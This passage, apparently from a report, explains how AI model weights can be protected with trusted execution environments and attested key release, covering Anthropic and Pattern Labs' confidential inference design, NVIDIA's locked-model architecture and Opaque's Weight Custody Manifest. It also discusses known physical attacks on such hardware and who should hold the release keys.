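The United Kingdom has gone further than the CLOUD Act on encryption. In January 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to iCloud backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys only on users' devices. Apple had no key to hand over, so it would have had to redesign the feature. Instead, it withdrew the feature from new British users in February and challenged the order before a tribunal. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users. A developer whose cloud provider has no key could face a similar demand to change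 the system, and like Apple it might have to choose between weakening the protection and withdrawing the service.

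## Anthropic's design for running Claude on machines it does not control

On an ordinary server, the cloud provider can read a running model's weights in memory, even if someone else holds the encryption key. The June 2025 white paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, *Confidential Inference Systems*, describes a design intended to prevent this. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, says the paper came from a research collaboration. The paper is a blueprint for developers and cloud providers and does not document how Claude ran at the time.

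### Three parties that do not trust one another

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic involves three parties. The developer wants to hide its weights, the end customer wants to hide prompts and replies, and the cloud provider wants to assure them both that it can't see the weights or the messages. Each party treats the other two as possible attackers.

The design also assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the server's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted checkpoint. An attacker could have that control because it broke in or because it owns the machines.

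This assumption is much stricter than the one behind hold your own key (HYOK), where the provider's systems get a readable data key with every approved request. In Anthropic's design, the provider's systems outside the TEE should never receive one.

The design covers only inference, so a readable backup on the developer's own network would defeat it. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer's staff might have no access to the weights. The developer could train the model inside a TEE, or destroy the readable copy as soon as it has encrypted the model.

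### The path of the weights

The developer of the one-terabyte model would encrypt the checkpoint on its own systems and upload it to the provider's storage. That storage can have weaker protection than the TEE, but it still needs some, because a thief could keep the encrypted file for years and decrypt it if the key leaked or someone found a way to break the encryption.

When the provider starts a server, its software launches a TEE and copies the encrypted checkpoint into it. A program inside the TEE, called the loader, obtains the data key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The loader can communicate outside the TEE only through a channel to the provider's software, which relays messages to the key service and the end customer.

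The loader contains no secrets, so the developer can let the other parties inspect it. The developer could also use the same loader for several versions of Claude. But the loader must do nothing with the weights beyond what inference requires. If it wrote them to an ordinary disk, for example, it would defeat the design even if the hardware worked perfectly.

### Attested key release, step by step

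The loader now has a terabyte of encrypted weights and needs the 32-byte data key. The key service holds the wrapping key and has a list of approved loaders, each identified by a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software. The exchange can work like this:

1. **Fresh challenge.** The loader contacts the key service, which replies with a random number that it has never used before. This prevents an attacker from recording an old attestation and presenting it again.
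2. **Signed measurement.** The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt it. The hardware then signs a statement containing the random number, the public key and the measurement. This prevents a modified loader from posing as the approved one, and prevents the provider from substituting its own public key.
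3. **Policy check.** The key service verifies the signature, the random number and the measurement. It should also reject a TEE running in debug mode, which would let the operator inspect its memory. This keeps the key from unapproved software and from old loaders with known faults.
4. **Sealed key.** The loader sends the wrapped data key. The key service unwraps it, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back. This prevents the provider's software, which carries the messages, from reading the data key on the way.

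In the notation used earlier:

sealed data key = Encrypt(TEE's public key, data key)

The random number is an addition to the exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline. Without it, an attacker who had extracted the private key tied to an old attestation could keep replaying that attestation indefinitely to obtain data keys. An attacker without the private key could still replay the attestation, but could not open the data key they received. The security company Trail of Bits found a similar weakness in Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, which Meta has since fixed.

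If everything works, the developer controls the wrapping key and decides which software may use it, while the provider's staff can't see the decrypted weights. A provider that received a US warrant for the weights could hand over only the encrypted checkpoint, unless it could break into the TEE.

The developer can withdraw access by removing a loader from the approved list. As with an external key manager, this stops new servers from loading the weights but doesn't affect servers already running. A rule that erases the weights unless the developer renews permission would be more reliable here than on an ordinary server, because the developer could use attestation to check that the provider hadn't removed the rule.

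The provider can always switch the machine off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trusted computing and blockchains, distinguishes confidentiality and integrity from availability, which means keeping a system running. TEEs can provide confidentiality and integrity, but a developer still depends on the provider for availability.

### Why the key service becomes a target

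An attacker who can't read the TEE's memory has good reason to go after the key service instead. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can write one that exports the weights and then ask for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to put the service:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's key management service (KMS), in the developer's account | It may already support attestation checks | The provider runs it, and an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the policy |
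| A machine the developer controls, possibly in another cloud | The model's host cannot edit the policy | The developer has to secure the service, check attestations correctly and connect over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

The provider's KMS is the most convenient choice but a poor one if the provider is the suspected attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the provider could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. A machine the developer controls fits this design better. It resembles an external key manager, except that it gives the data key to an approved program instead of an approved account.

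RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, are for models that need protection from the most capable attackers, including states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read these levels as effectively requiring the key service to be inside the TEE. That would protect the key from the developer's employees as well as the provider's. It would also complicate key custody, because the developer could withdraw access only in ways the software already allowed.

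Wherever the service runs, the developer should log each use of the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder would then have much less time to request the key, but a replacement server might have to wait for someone to reconnect the service.

### Why the build process becomes a target

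The key service identifies a loader by its measurement, which does not show whether the loader is safe. Suppose an attacker breaks into the computer that builds the loader from its source code and adds a few lines that copy the weights out. If the developer then measures this program and puts it on the approved list, it will pass every later check.

Reading the loader's source code wouldn't reveal malicious code added during the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program. The developer and the provider can then each build the loader and compare the results. An attacker would have to compromise both builds in the same way, or hide the malicious code in something both builds use, such as a compiler.

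Reproducible builds are difficult to achieve. Trail of Bits rated the lack of them in Meta's WhatsApp service a high-severity problem, and by late 2025 neither Meta nor Apple had made the builds for its private AI cloud fully reproducible. Without a reproducible build, the parties can use tools that compare the finished program with its source code, or rely on a loader that an outside organisation has built and checked.

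An approved loader can still have bugs. The provider's software handles everything that enters the TEE, so it could send a malformed message designed to make the loader leak data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping the loader small, with as little outside code as possible. When the developer fixes a serious bug, it must also remove the old loader from the approved list, or an attacker could start the faulty version and request the key.

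### Extending the protection to AI chips

The protection also has to cover the AI chips, or accelerators, which have their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this.

With native support, the accelerator has its own TEE. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them in its private memory, switches off its debugging tools and provides its own attestation. The data key can go straight to the accelerator, so that the main processor only passes along encrypted data. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator.

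With a trusted bridge, the main processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) takes exclusive control of an ordinary accelerator. Either hardware restrictions block other programs from reaching the accelerator, or the whole virtual server counts as the TEE. The weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the arrangement is "not airtight". The accelerator's memory also needs separate protection. A bridge may keep out other software on the server, but it gives less assurance against someone with physical access to the hardware.

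Large models have to be split across several chips, which the two companies leave out of scope. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. The chips constantly exchange results, and sometimes weights, over fast connections that a developer would also have to protect. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell generation can encrypt these connections.

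### What physical attacks have shown

TEEs are good at keeping out someone who controls a server's software, but academic researchers showed in 2025 that TEEs are much weaker against someone who can physically open the server.

In October, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors that also undermined NVIDIA's protection for AI chips. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. A few weeks earlier, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had defeated Intel and AMD protections on servers with older memory, using a device that cost about $50.

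This work showed that an attacker with physical access can sometimes read what a TEE is protecting, and can also obtain the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. Losing the signing keys is worse for attested key release, because the attacker could forge an attestation that passes every check, and the key service would then give them the data key.

The attacks require physical access to a server and generally administrator control of its software, neither of which a criminal working over the internet has. The provider that owns the building has both, so it is the party best placed to carry out the attacks.

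Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its protection covers. In practice, the chip makers expect the data centre's owner to keep attackers away from the machines. That is reasonable if the developer is worried about break-ins, but it doesn't protect the developer against the owner.

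It also weakens the case for using TEEs to protect the most dangerous models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include TEEs that resist physical attacks. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA say their products do not offer this protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical access among the technology's inherent risks, and say that some of these risks may fall outside what the design is meant to prevent.

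A developer could limit the damage by accepting attestations only from processors it has registered, so that a key extracted from an unregistered machine could not be used to forge one. The provider could still attack the registered machines, because they are in its building. Hardware that reveals tampering and a contract that lets the developer inspect the servers would be better defences. Apple scans the circuit boards for its private AI cloud during manufacture and checks a sample of machines again after installation, though it owns that hardware rather than renting it.

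The design would still make theft by the provider considerably harder. On an ordinary server, one engineer with administrator access might be able to copy the weights quietly. With TEEs, someone would also have to tamper with hardware, probably with help from whoever controls the building. A curious employee probably couldn't arrange that, but a team with an executive's backing could, and that is the threat at the centre of the dispute over Anthropic's security policy.

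The chipmaker also matters because it determines whether the attestation depends on a company other than the cloud provider. It does with Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware, but not with Amazon's Nitro hardware and Trainium accelerators or Google's own accelerators, called TPUs.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have said

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda led by researchers at Irregular and RAND, is the clearest public evidence of adoption. It reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, and OpenAI with Microsoft, to bring confidential computing (processing data inside attested TEEs) into production. It describes this work as "underway" and says there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems.

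None of the three developers is known to have announced that another company's machines run its frontier model under attested key release. Their statements do show interest:

| Developer | What it has said or done | What that establishes about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published the 2025 design and brought in staff from Opaque Systems, a confidential computing company, in October 2026 | It is investing in the technology, but has not said that Claude's weights depend on it |
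| OpenAI | Called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, and in late 2025 put stronger encryption of ChatGPT messages on its long-term roadmap | It wants this protection for AI hardware, but the ChatGPT plan concerns users' messages |
| Google | Specified confidential computing for the highest-risk models in its Frontier Safety Framework, and launched Private AI Compute on its TPUs in 2025 | It has a working service, but one that protects users' data on Google's own machines |

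Reports of Anthropic's deal with Opaque differ. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) calls it an acquisition, while *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) reports that Anthropic took on the team and that Opaque was winding down. Opaque already counted Anthropic among its customers in May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Opaque's technology lets AI systems work with sensitive data while hardware protects that data. Anthropic plans to use the technology to secure the work of AI agents, according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026). Opaque's engineers could also help protect weights, but the deal is better evidence of plans to protect customer data than of plans to protect weights.

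Suitable hardware is available. Gekker and colleagues list NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI300 with SEV-SNP, and AWS's Nitro and Trainium. SEV-SNP is a trusted execution environment (TEE) feature of AMD's CPUs, so the MI300 may need something closer to a trusted bridge. Google Cloud rents out confidential machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and encrypts data as it travels between the CPU and the GPU.

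Microsoft's cloud runs Claude on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, as Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure*. A chip that supports confidential computing can run with the feature switched off, so the choice of chip doesn't show whether Anthropic uses confidential computing.

Smaller developers have gone further in public. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere already sells confidential inference and plans to publish all the software that runs the service so that outside auditors can check it for leaks. This shows that the technology is ready for paying customers, at least for protecting prompts at Cohere's scale.

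Anthropic would face a harder engineering job because it runs Claude on several kinds of accelerator. Attestation has no common standard, so Anthropic's key service would have to check a different form of evidence from each kind. Gekker and colleagues also note that keys are difficult to manage at scale, and that faults are difficult to investigate when engineers can't look inside the TEE.

### How security experts rank the idea

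Gekker and colleagues published their agenda in July 2026. They drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects from five interviews, then held a workshop with 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort required, and the researchers counted the existing work on each project. The final list had 68 projects.

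The researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, then averaged them. This gives a rating of 5 enormous weight. They also calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing for weights, code and other key components | 42.73 | 0.02 |
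| Tamper-proof hardware for storing and using weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Public collection of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. Its average score is what 11 experts would produce if four gave it a 5 and seven gave it a 4. The experts also agreed unusually closely, with a standard deviation of 0.52 on the original five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects.

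Confidential computing had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. Worked back from the scores, effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one is roughly 2,100 for confidential computing and 4 for the collection of resources. The low score therefore reflects how hard the work is and how many groups are already doing it. This is useful to a donor choosing where to put the next grant, but it matters less to a developer deciding whether to protect its own weights, because another company's project won't protect them.

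The project on tamper-proof hardware, which has a separate entry, relates more closely to the problem of physical attacks. The experts thought it important too, but rated it somewhat lower and disagreed about it more.

These rankings come from a small group that the researchers recruited largely through professional networks. Irregular helped design the survey, co-wrote the 2025 paper on confidential inference and sells security services to AI developers. The researchers disclosed Irregular's commercial interests, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The scores are good evidence that informed people take confidential computing seriously, but they don't show whether Anthropic's design would keep a determined cloud provider out.

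## Locked models on the customer's own hardware: NVIDIA's reference architecture and the Weight Custody Manifest

A hospital or ministry may refuse to send its records to any outside company, including a cloud provider. It can run an open model on its own machines, but most developers of frontier models don't publish their weights. A developer that gave such a customer a readable copy of the weights would have only a contract to rely on, much as Anthropic does on classified networks.

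A locked model is meant to protect both the developer's weights and the customer's prompts. The developer ships an encrypted checkpoint that the customer's machine can decrypt only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The customer runs the model and keeps its prompts on site, but never gets readable weights. The key reaches the TEE through the same kind of attested exchange as in Anthropic's design, but here the end customer owns the machines, so the developer has to hide the weights from the customer using them.

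NVIDIA's reference architecture for this, last updated in June 2026, is a tested combination of hardware and software that others can copy. Its *Introduction* compares three ways to supply a model. A cloud service protects the developer's weights, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. NVIDIA also expects heavy users to prefer the predictable cost of their own machines to paying for each request. It sells the hardware, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

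### What each party controls

The developer supplies a complete virtual machine, with its own operating system and model server, and the customer's hardware runs it inside a TEE. Every program that handles readable weights, prompts or replies has to be inside that protected machine, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it should never get |
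|---|---|---|
| Developer ("model provider") | The weights, the contents of the virtual machine, and the policy for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs |
| End customer ("enterprise data owner") | Who may use the model, what data goes in, and how long anyone keeps it | Readable weights or the keys to them |
| Platform operator | The physical machines, firmware, network and storage | Readable weights, keys, or the contents of the running machine's memory |
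| Key-release authority | The list of approved measurements and the key management service (KMS) | Administrator access to the machines that run the model |

The platform operator could be a sovereign cloud or the customer's own IT department. If it is the IT department, the customer fills two of the four roles and lacks only the weights and the keys.

NVIDIA's main addition to the designs described so far is making the key-release authority a separate party. The developer normally controls the key service in Anthropic's design, but in NVIDIA's, another company or the customer might run it. NVIDIA leaves that choice to each deployment.

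### Where the key is stored

NVIDIA's *Conclusion* states that the developer controls the keys. But in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer puts the keys and the release policy into an "on-prem KMS", which appears to mean a key management system in the customer's building.

Both descriptions can be accurate if the customer owns the key management hardware and the developer sets its rules. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested version of this arrangement, in which the security company Fortanix supplies the software that checks attestations and the system that stores the keys. Fortanix can host both, or the customer can run them in its own data centre. The developer controls the policy for the model's key either way, while the customer controls the infrastructure.

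In the customer-run version, the developer's control depends on how well the key management system is locked against changes. If the customer's administrator could change the policy or add a program to the approved list, the customer could give itself the weights. NVIDIA acknowledges that the architecture doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. When that administrator works for the customer, the developer is therefore unprotected against one of the main people it is worried about.

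Fortanix isn't essential to the design. NVIDIA has a second version for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many servers, and has tested it with key-release software from Red Hat. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes exploratory work on a similar design with the open-source project Tinfoil. Red Hat did not offer that work as a supported product.

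### The limits NVIDIA admits

NVIDIA says the architecture should stop an administrator from reading the weights with ordinary tools and a thief from reading them off a disk. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing or memory use.

Those exclusions matter more here than in a rented data centre, because a customer that owns the server has the physical access that the 2025 attacks on TEEs needed. It can also work on an attack for as long as it likes, with none of the developer's staff on site.

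Most customers wouldn't try to steal the weights. A bank would risk prosecution for a copy that would soon be out of date, and it would lose access to the next version. A government that owns the data centre has less to fear from prosecution, and a technician might act without the customer's approval. The developer's risk also grows with the number of sites, because each one holds the same weights. If 50 customers each had a 1% chance per year of a successful physical attack, independently of one another, the chance of at least one would be about 40%.

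The customer also takes a risk, because it runs a program that someone else wrote and encrypted. NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect the customer from a malicious virtual machine supplied by the developer, faulty model software, or an application that records prompts in its logs. A TEE makes a malicious virtual machine harder to detect, because the customer's own administrators can't look inside it.

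The customer's best defence is to restrict which network connections the virtual machine may open. The Fortanix version limits these to the attestation service, the key service and a few approved addresses. A dishonest developer might still hide small amounts of data in that traffic. For sensitive work, NVIDIA suggests that customers may want an outside audit, a review of the source code or a reproducible build. Anthropic's design makes a source code review easier because its loader contains no secrets. But NVIDIA promises developers that they will keep control of their source code as well as their weights, so some may refuse to show it.

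The customer can also switch the machine off, cut its network connection or refuse to start it. That costs the developer some revenue but doesn't expose the weights.

### Size and speed

The Fortanix version has passed its tests on a Dell server with eight NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 chips, which together have about 760 GiB of memory. The one-terabyte model used throughout wouldn't fit, because its weights alone need about 931 GiB. Rounding each weight from two bytes to one would halve the checkpoint to about 466 GiB, leaving nearly 300 GiB for the text the model is working on. NVIDIA's larger B200 and B300 systems can encrypt the links between up to eight chips.

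Encryption slows the model slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests of an open model with 397 billion weights on a B300 system, with protection on and off, at 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Protection reduced output by between 1% and 7.5%. NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", which is close to its best results; the average across the 14 tests is about 96%. A developer or customer that cares about protecting a frontier model is unlikely to reject encryption over a 4% loss, although NVIDIA ran these tests itself on software it had helped to tune.

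The same engineers say attestation is typically "a one-time startup event". The key-release authority checks the machine, hands over the key and has no further role. As with an external key manager, withdrawing approval later doesn't stop a model that is already running.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, a month before Anthropic hired its staff, the confidential computing company Opaque published a proposal to address this problem. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is an open format for stating who may unlock a model, on what kind of machine, and for how long. Imran Siddique, then Opaque's chief platform officer, said existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, while "WCM protects the model from the customer" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

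A manifest is a small file that identifies a particular set of weights and contains the policy for releasing their key. Siddique explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The policy lists the approved measurements of the model-serving software and the hardware evidence that a machine must provide. The builder (normally the developer) and the custodian (which runs the key-release service) both sign it, and the customer can read the policy.

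The custodian's software, called the key broker, releases the key only to a TEE whose attestation matches the manifest.

The protected software can keep the key only if it renews its authorisation at intervals set in advance. If it misses a renewal, it must stop answering prompts and wipe the key. Suppose 200 servers on customers' premises renew every hour, at times spread evenly through the hour, and the developer has the custodian stop renewing at noon. About 100 servers would stop by 12:30 and all of them by 1 p.m., whereas in the earlier example with an external key manager, about half the servers were still running a month later.

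Attestation keeps the customer from deleting the renewal rule. Disconnecting from the network wouldn't help the customer keep the model either, because the software would then miss its renewal.

The rule requires the software to measure how much time has passed on a machine the customer controls. If the software relied on a clock that the customer could slow down, it could count a week as an hour. Siddique notes that a deployment needs a suitable time source.

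Wiping the key isn't enough either, because the decrypted weights are still in memory. A developer would want the software to erase them too, in case someone later finds a way to read the memory. Siddique also warns that a program's own record of having wiped a key doesn't prove the memory is clear.

Renewal is least attractive to customers that fear losing the model, because it lets whoever controls the custodian switch the model off remotely. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having this power over Claude. A failure at the custodian would also stop the model. With a renewal period of a week, the model could keep running through a weekend outage, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault might have to wait up to seven days for the last server to stop.

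### One changed measurement

Opaque has published an example that anyone can run on an ordinary computer. It creates a manifest for a closed model, signs it with the builder's and the custodian's keys, and checks both signatures. It then configures the broker to accept only that manifest.

The broker has to know beforehand which manifest, or which signers, to trust. Otherwise, a thief could write a manifest approving a program that steals weights, sign it with two keys of their own, and present it to the broker with two valid signatures.

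The example requests the key twice, each time with a fresh challenge. The first request reports the approved measurement, and the broker releases the key. The second reports a different measurement, as if someone had modified the serving software. The manifest and its signatures are unchanged, but the broker refuses, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

On a real machine, the modification might be a single added line that writes the weights to a disk. The broker wouldn't have to analyze what the line did, because any change to the measured software changes the measurement. The rule is also inconvenient, because even a harmless security update changes the measurement. The builder and custodian have to approve the new version before the customer installs it, or the model won't start.

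As in Anthropic's design, a matching measurement doesn't show that the software is safe.

### How much evidence there is

The example tests only the decision rule. It uses a placeholder key and synthetic attestations, so ordinary software writes the evidence that a TEE would normally sign. Pogorelec points out that the broker and the supposedly protected server run in the same unprotected program.

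Opaque also supplies a test suite with 91 checks, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The checks cover manifest signatures, decisions to release keys, custody while the model is running, and the tracking of models derived from the original. All 91 pass, but the suite's hardware certificates are also synthetic, and it doesn't verify evidence from GPUs, the chips that would hold most of the weights. Siddique calls the run a self-test and says it isn't independent certification.

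Opaque told Pogorelec that it had run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This suggests that the protocol works with genuine attestations. It is little evidence of how the protocol would hold up against a hostile hardware owner, since the AMD and Intel machines were in buildings that Microsoft and Google guard.

The company also reported that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is useful evidence against tampering during the build, to which auditors found Meta's private AI service vulnerable. But both builds used the same source code, so they would share any mistakes in it.

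No amount of testing at this level would address attestations forged with a stolen hardware key. Opaque acknowledges this and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

Opaque sold confidential computing, so it stood to gain if developers adopted the format. Siddique's article is Opaque's account of its own work, published on the website of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation that Opaque had joined in July (Opaque, 2026). Siddique acknowledges in a heading that an open format needs independent implementations, but none is publicly known, and no frontier developer has announced that it ships weights under a manifest.

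The deal with Anthropic makes the format's future harder to predict. If Opaque is winding down, as one report said, the specification could lose its maintainer before it reaches version 1.0. But Anthropic now employs people who know how to lock a model on a customer's machine, and it might use the idea whatever happens to the format.

### Locked models already on sale

Some developers sell proprietary models that run on customers' own machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists two examples that use the company's confidential computing. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, works with Dell to protect its weights on Dell's on-premises AI systems. Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, works with Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted at regulated customers' sites, even while the model is running.

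NVIDIA's short descriptions of these products cover encryption but not key custody. Fortanix's role in the Deepgram product suggests an arrangement like the one in the reference architecture, with Deepgram setting the policy and Fortanix's software storing the key. SpaceXAI's arrangement is harder to guess because Dell could be supplying only the machines or also running the key service.

Google sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that customers can install in their own buildings, without an internet connection if necessary. Google supplies both the model and the software around it, so it can decide how the installation protects the weights. But a disconnected machine can't get a key from Google each time it restarts, so the key, or the service that releases it, has to be on the customer's site. Google's protection therefore depends on whether the customer's administrators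 can get around the software and hardware that guard the key.

The same is true of any locked model on an isolated network. The developer can make the key difficult to extract, but has to leave it with the customer and can't withdraw it remotely. A renewal rule could help if someone carried a fresh authorisation to the site every month, say, though the customer may well have chosen isolation to avoid that kind of dependence.

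### Who should run the key-release authority

There is a good case for having the chipmaker check the hardware, since it knows which signing keys it built into its processors. Cohere uses Intel's attestation service for its encrypted product, and NVIDIA runs a similar service for its own chips. These services can establish that a TEE is genuine, but someone else has to decide which software should receive the key.

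Three kinds of organisation could make that decision:

| Who runs it | The developer's position | The customer's position |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It can refuse new servers and, with renewal, stop running ones | It could lose the model in a dispute or a network failure |
| The customer | It depends on administrators who might release the key to themselves | It can work without any outside connection |
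| An independent custodian | It has to trust another company's staff and security | The developer can't cut it off without the custodian's help |

A developer with a frontier model should be reluctant to accept the second option unless tamper-resistant hardware enforces the policy and accepts changes only with the developer's signature. Without these protections, the customer could change the policy and gain access to the weights.

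WCM assumes there is a custodian, which signs the policy jointly with the builder. The signatures prove what the two agreed, even if the custodian later claims to have had different instructions. But they don't stop a dishonest custodian from releasing the key without checking the manifest, because the custodian runs the broker and could alter its program. The builder could reduce that risk by running the broker inside a TEE and checking its attestation, but that would add a second system to secure.

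Encrypting the data key in two layers, as AWS does in its External Key Store, would also help:

wrapped data key = Encrypt(custodian's key, Encrypt(developer's key, data key))

The developer's service would remove the inner layer and send the data key to the TEE, so the custodian alone couldn't release the key. But the customer would again depend on the developer every time a server started, which many customers want a custodian to prevent.

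For an ordinary company with a network connection, the simplest answer is probably for the developer to run the service, with a renewal period long enough to outlast an outage. The company already depends on the developer for updates, and a contract can limit the developer's reasons for cutting it off.

A government or a sovereign cloud has a stronger case for an independent custodian. The contract could require the custodian to stop the model if the developer reported a serious safety fault, but to keep it running through a commercial dispute or the developer's bankruptcy. OpenAI and Microsoft have published no such distinction between safety and commercial problems in their agreement. The Pentagon and Anthropic might have found one useful. The custodian would need the expertise to judge quickly whether a reported fault was real.

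The custodian's location would matter too. Suppose a French custodian had been releasing the key for Claude Fable 5 to a French ministry when the US export control order arrived in June 2026. Anthropic could have asked the custodian to stop, but the custodian might have refused and followed its contract with the ministry. The ministry would see that as the point of the arrangement. The US government might see it as a way around its export controls, and could forbid American developers from entering such arrangements.
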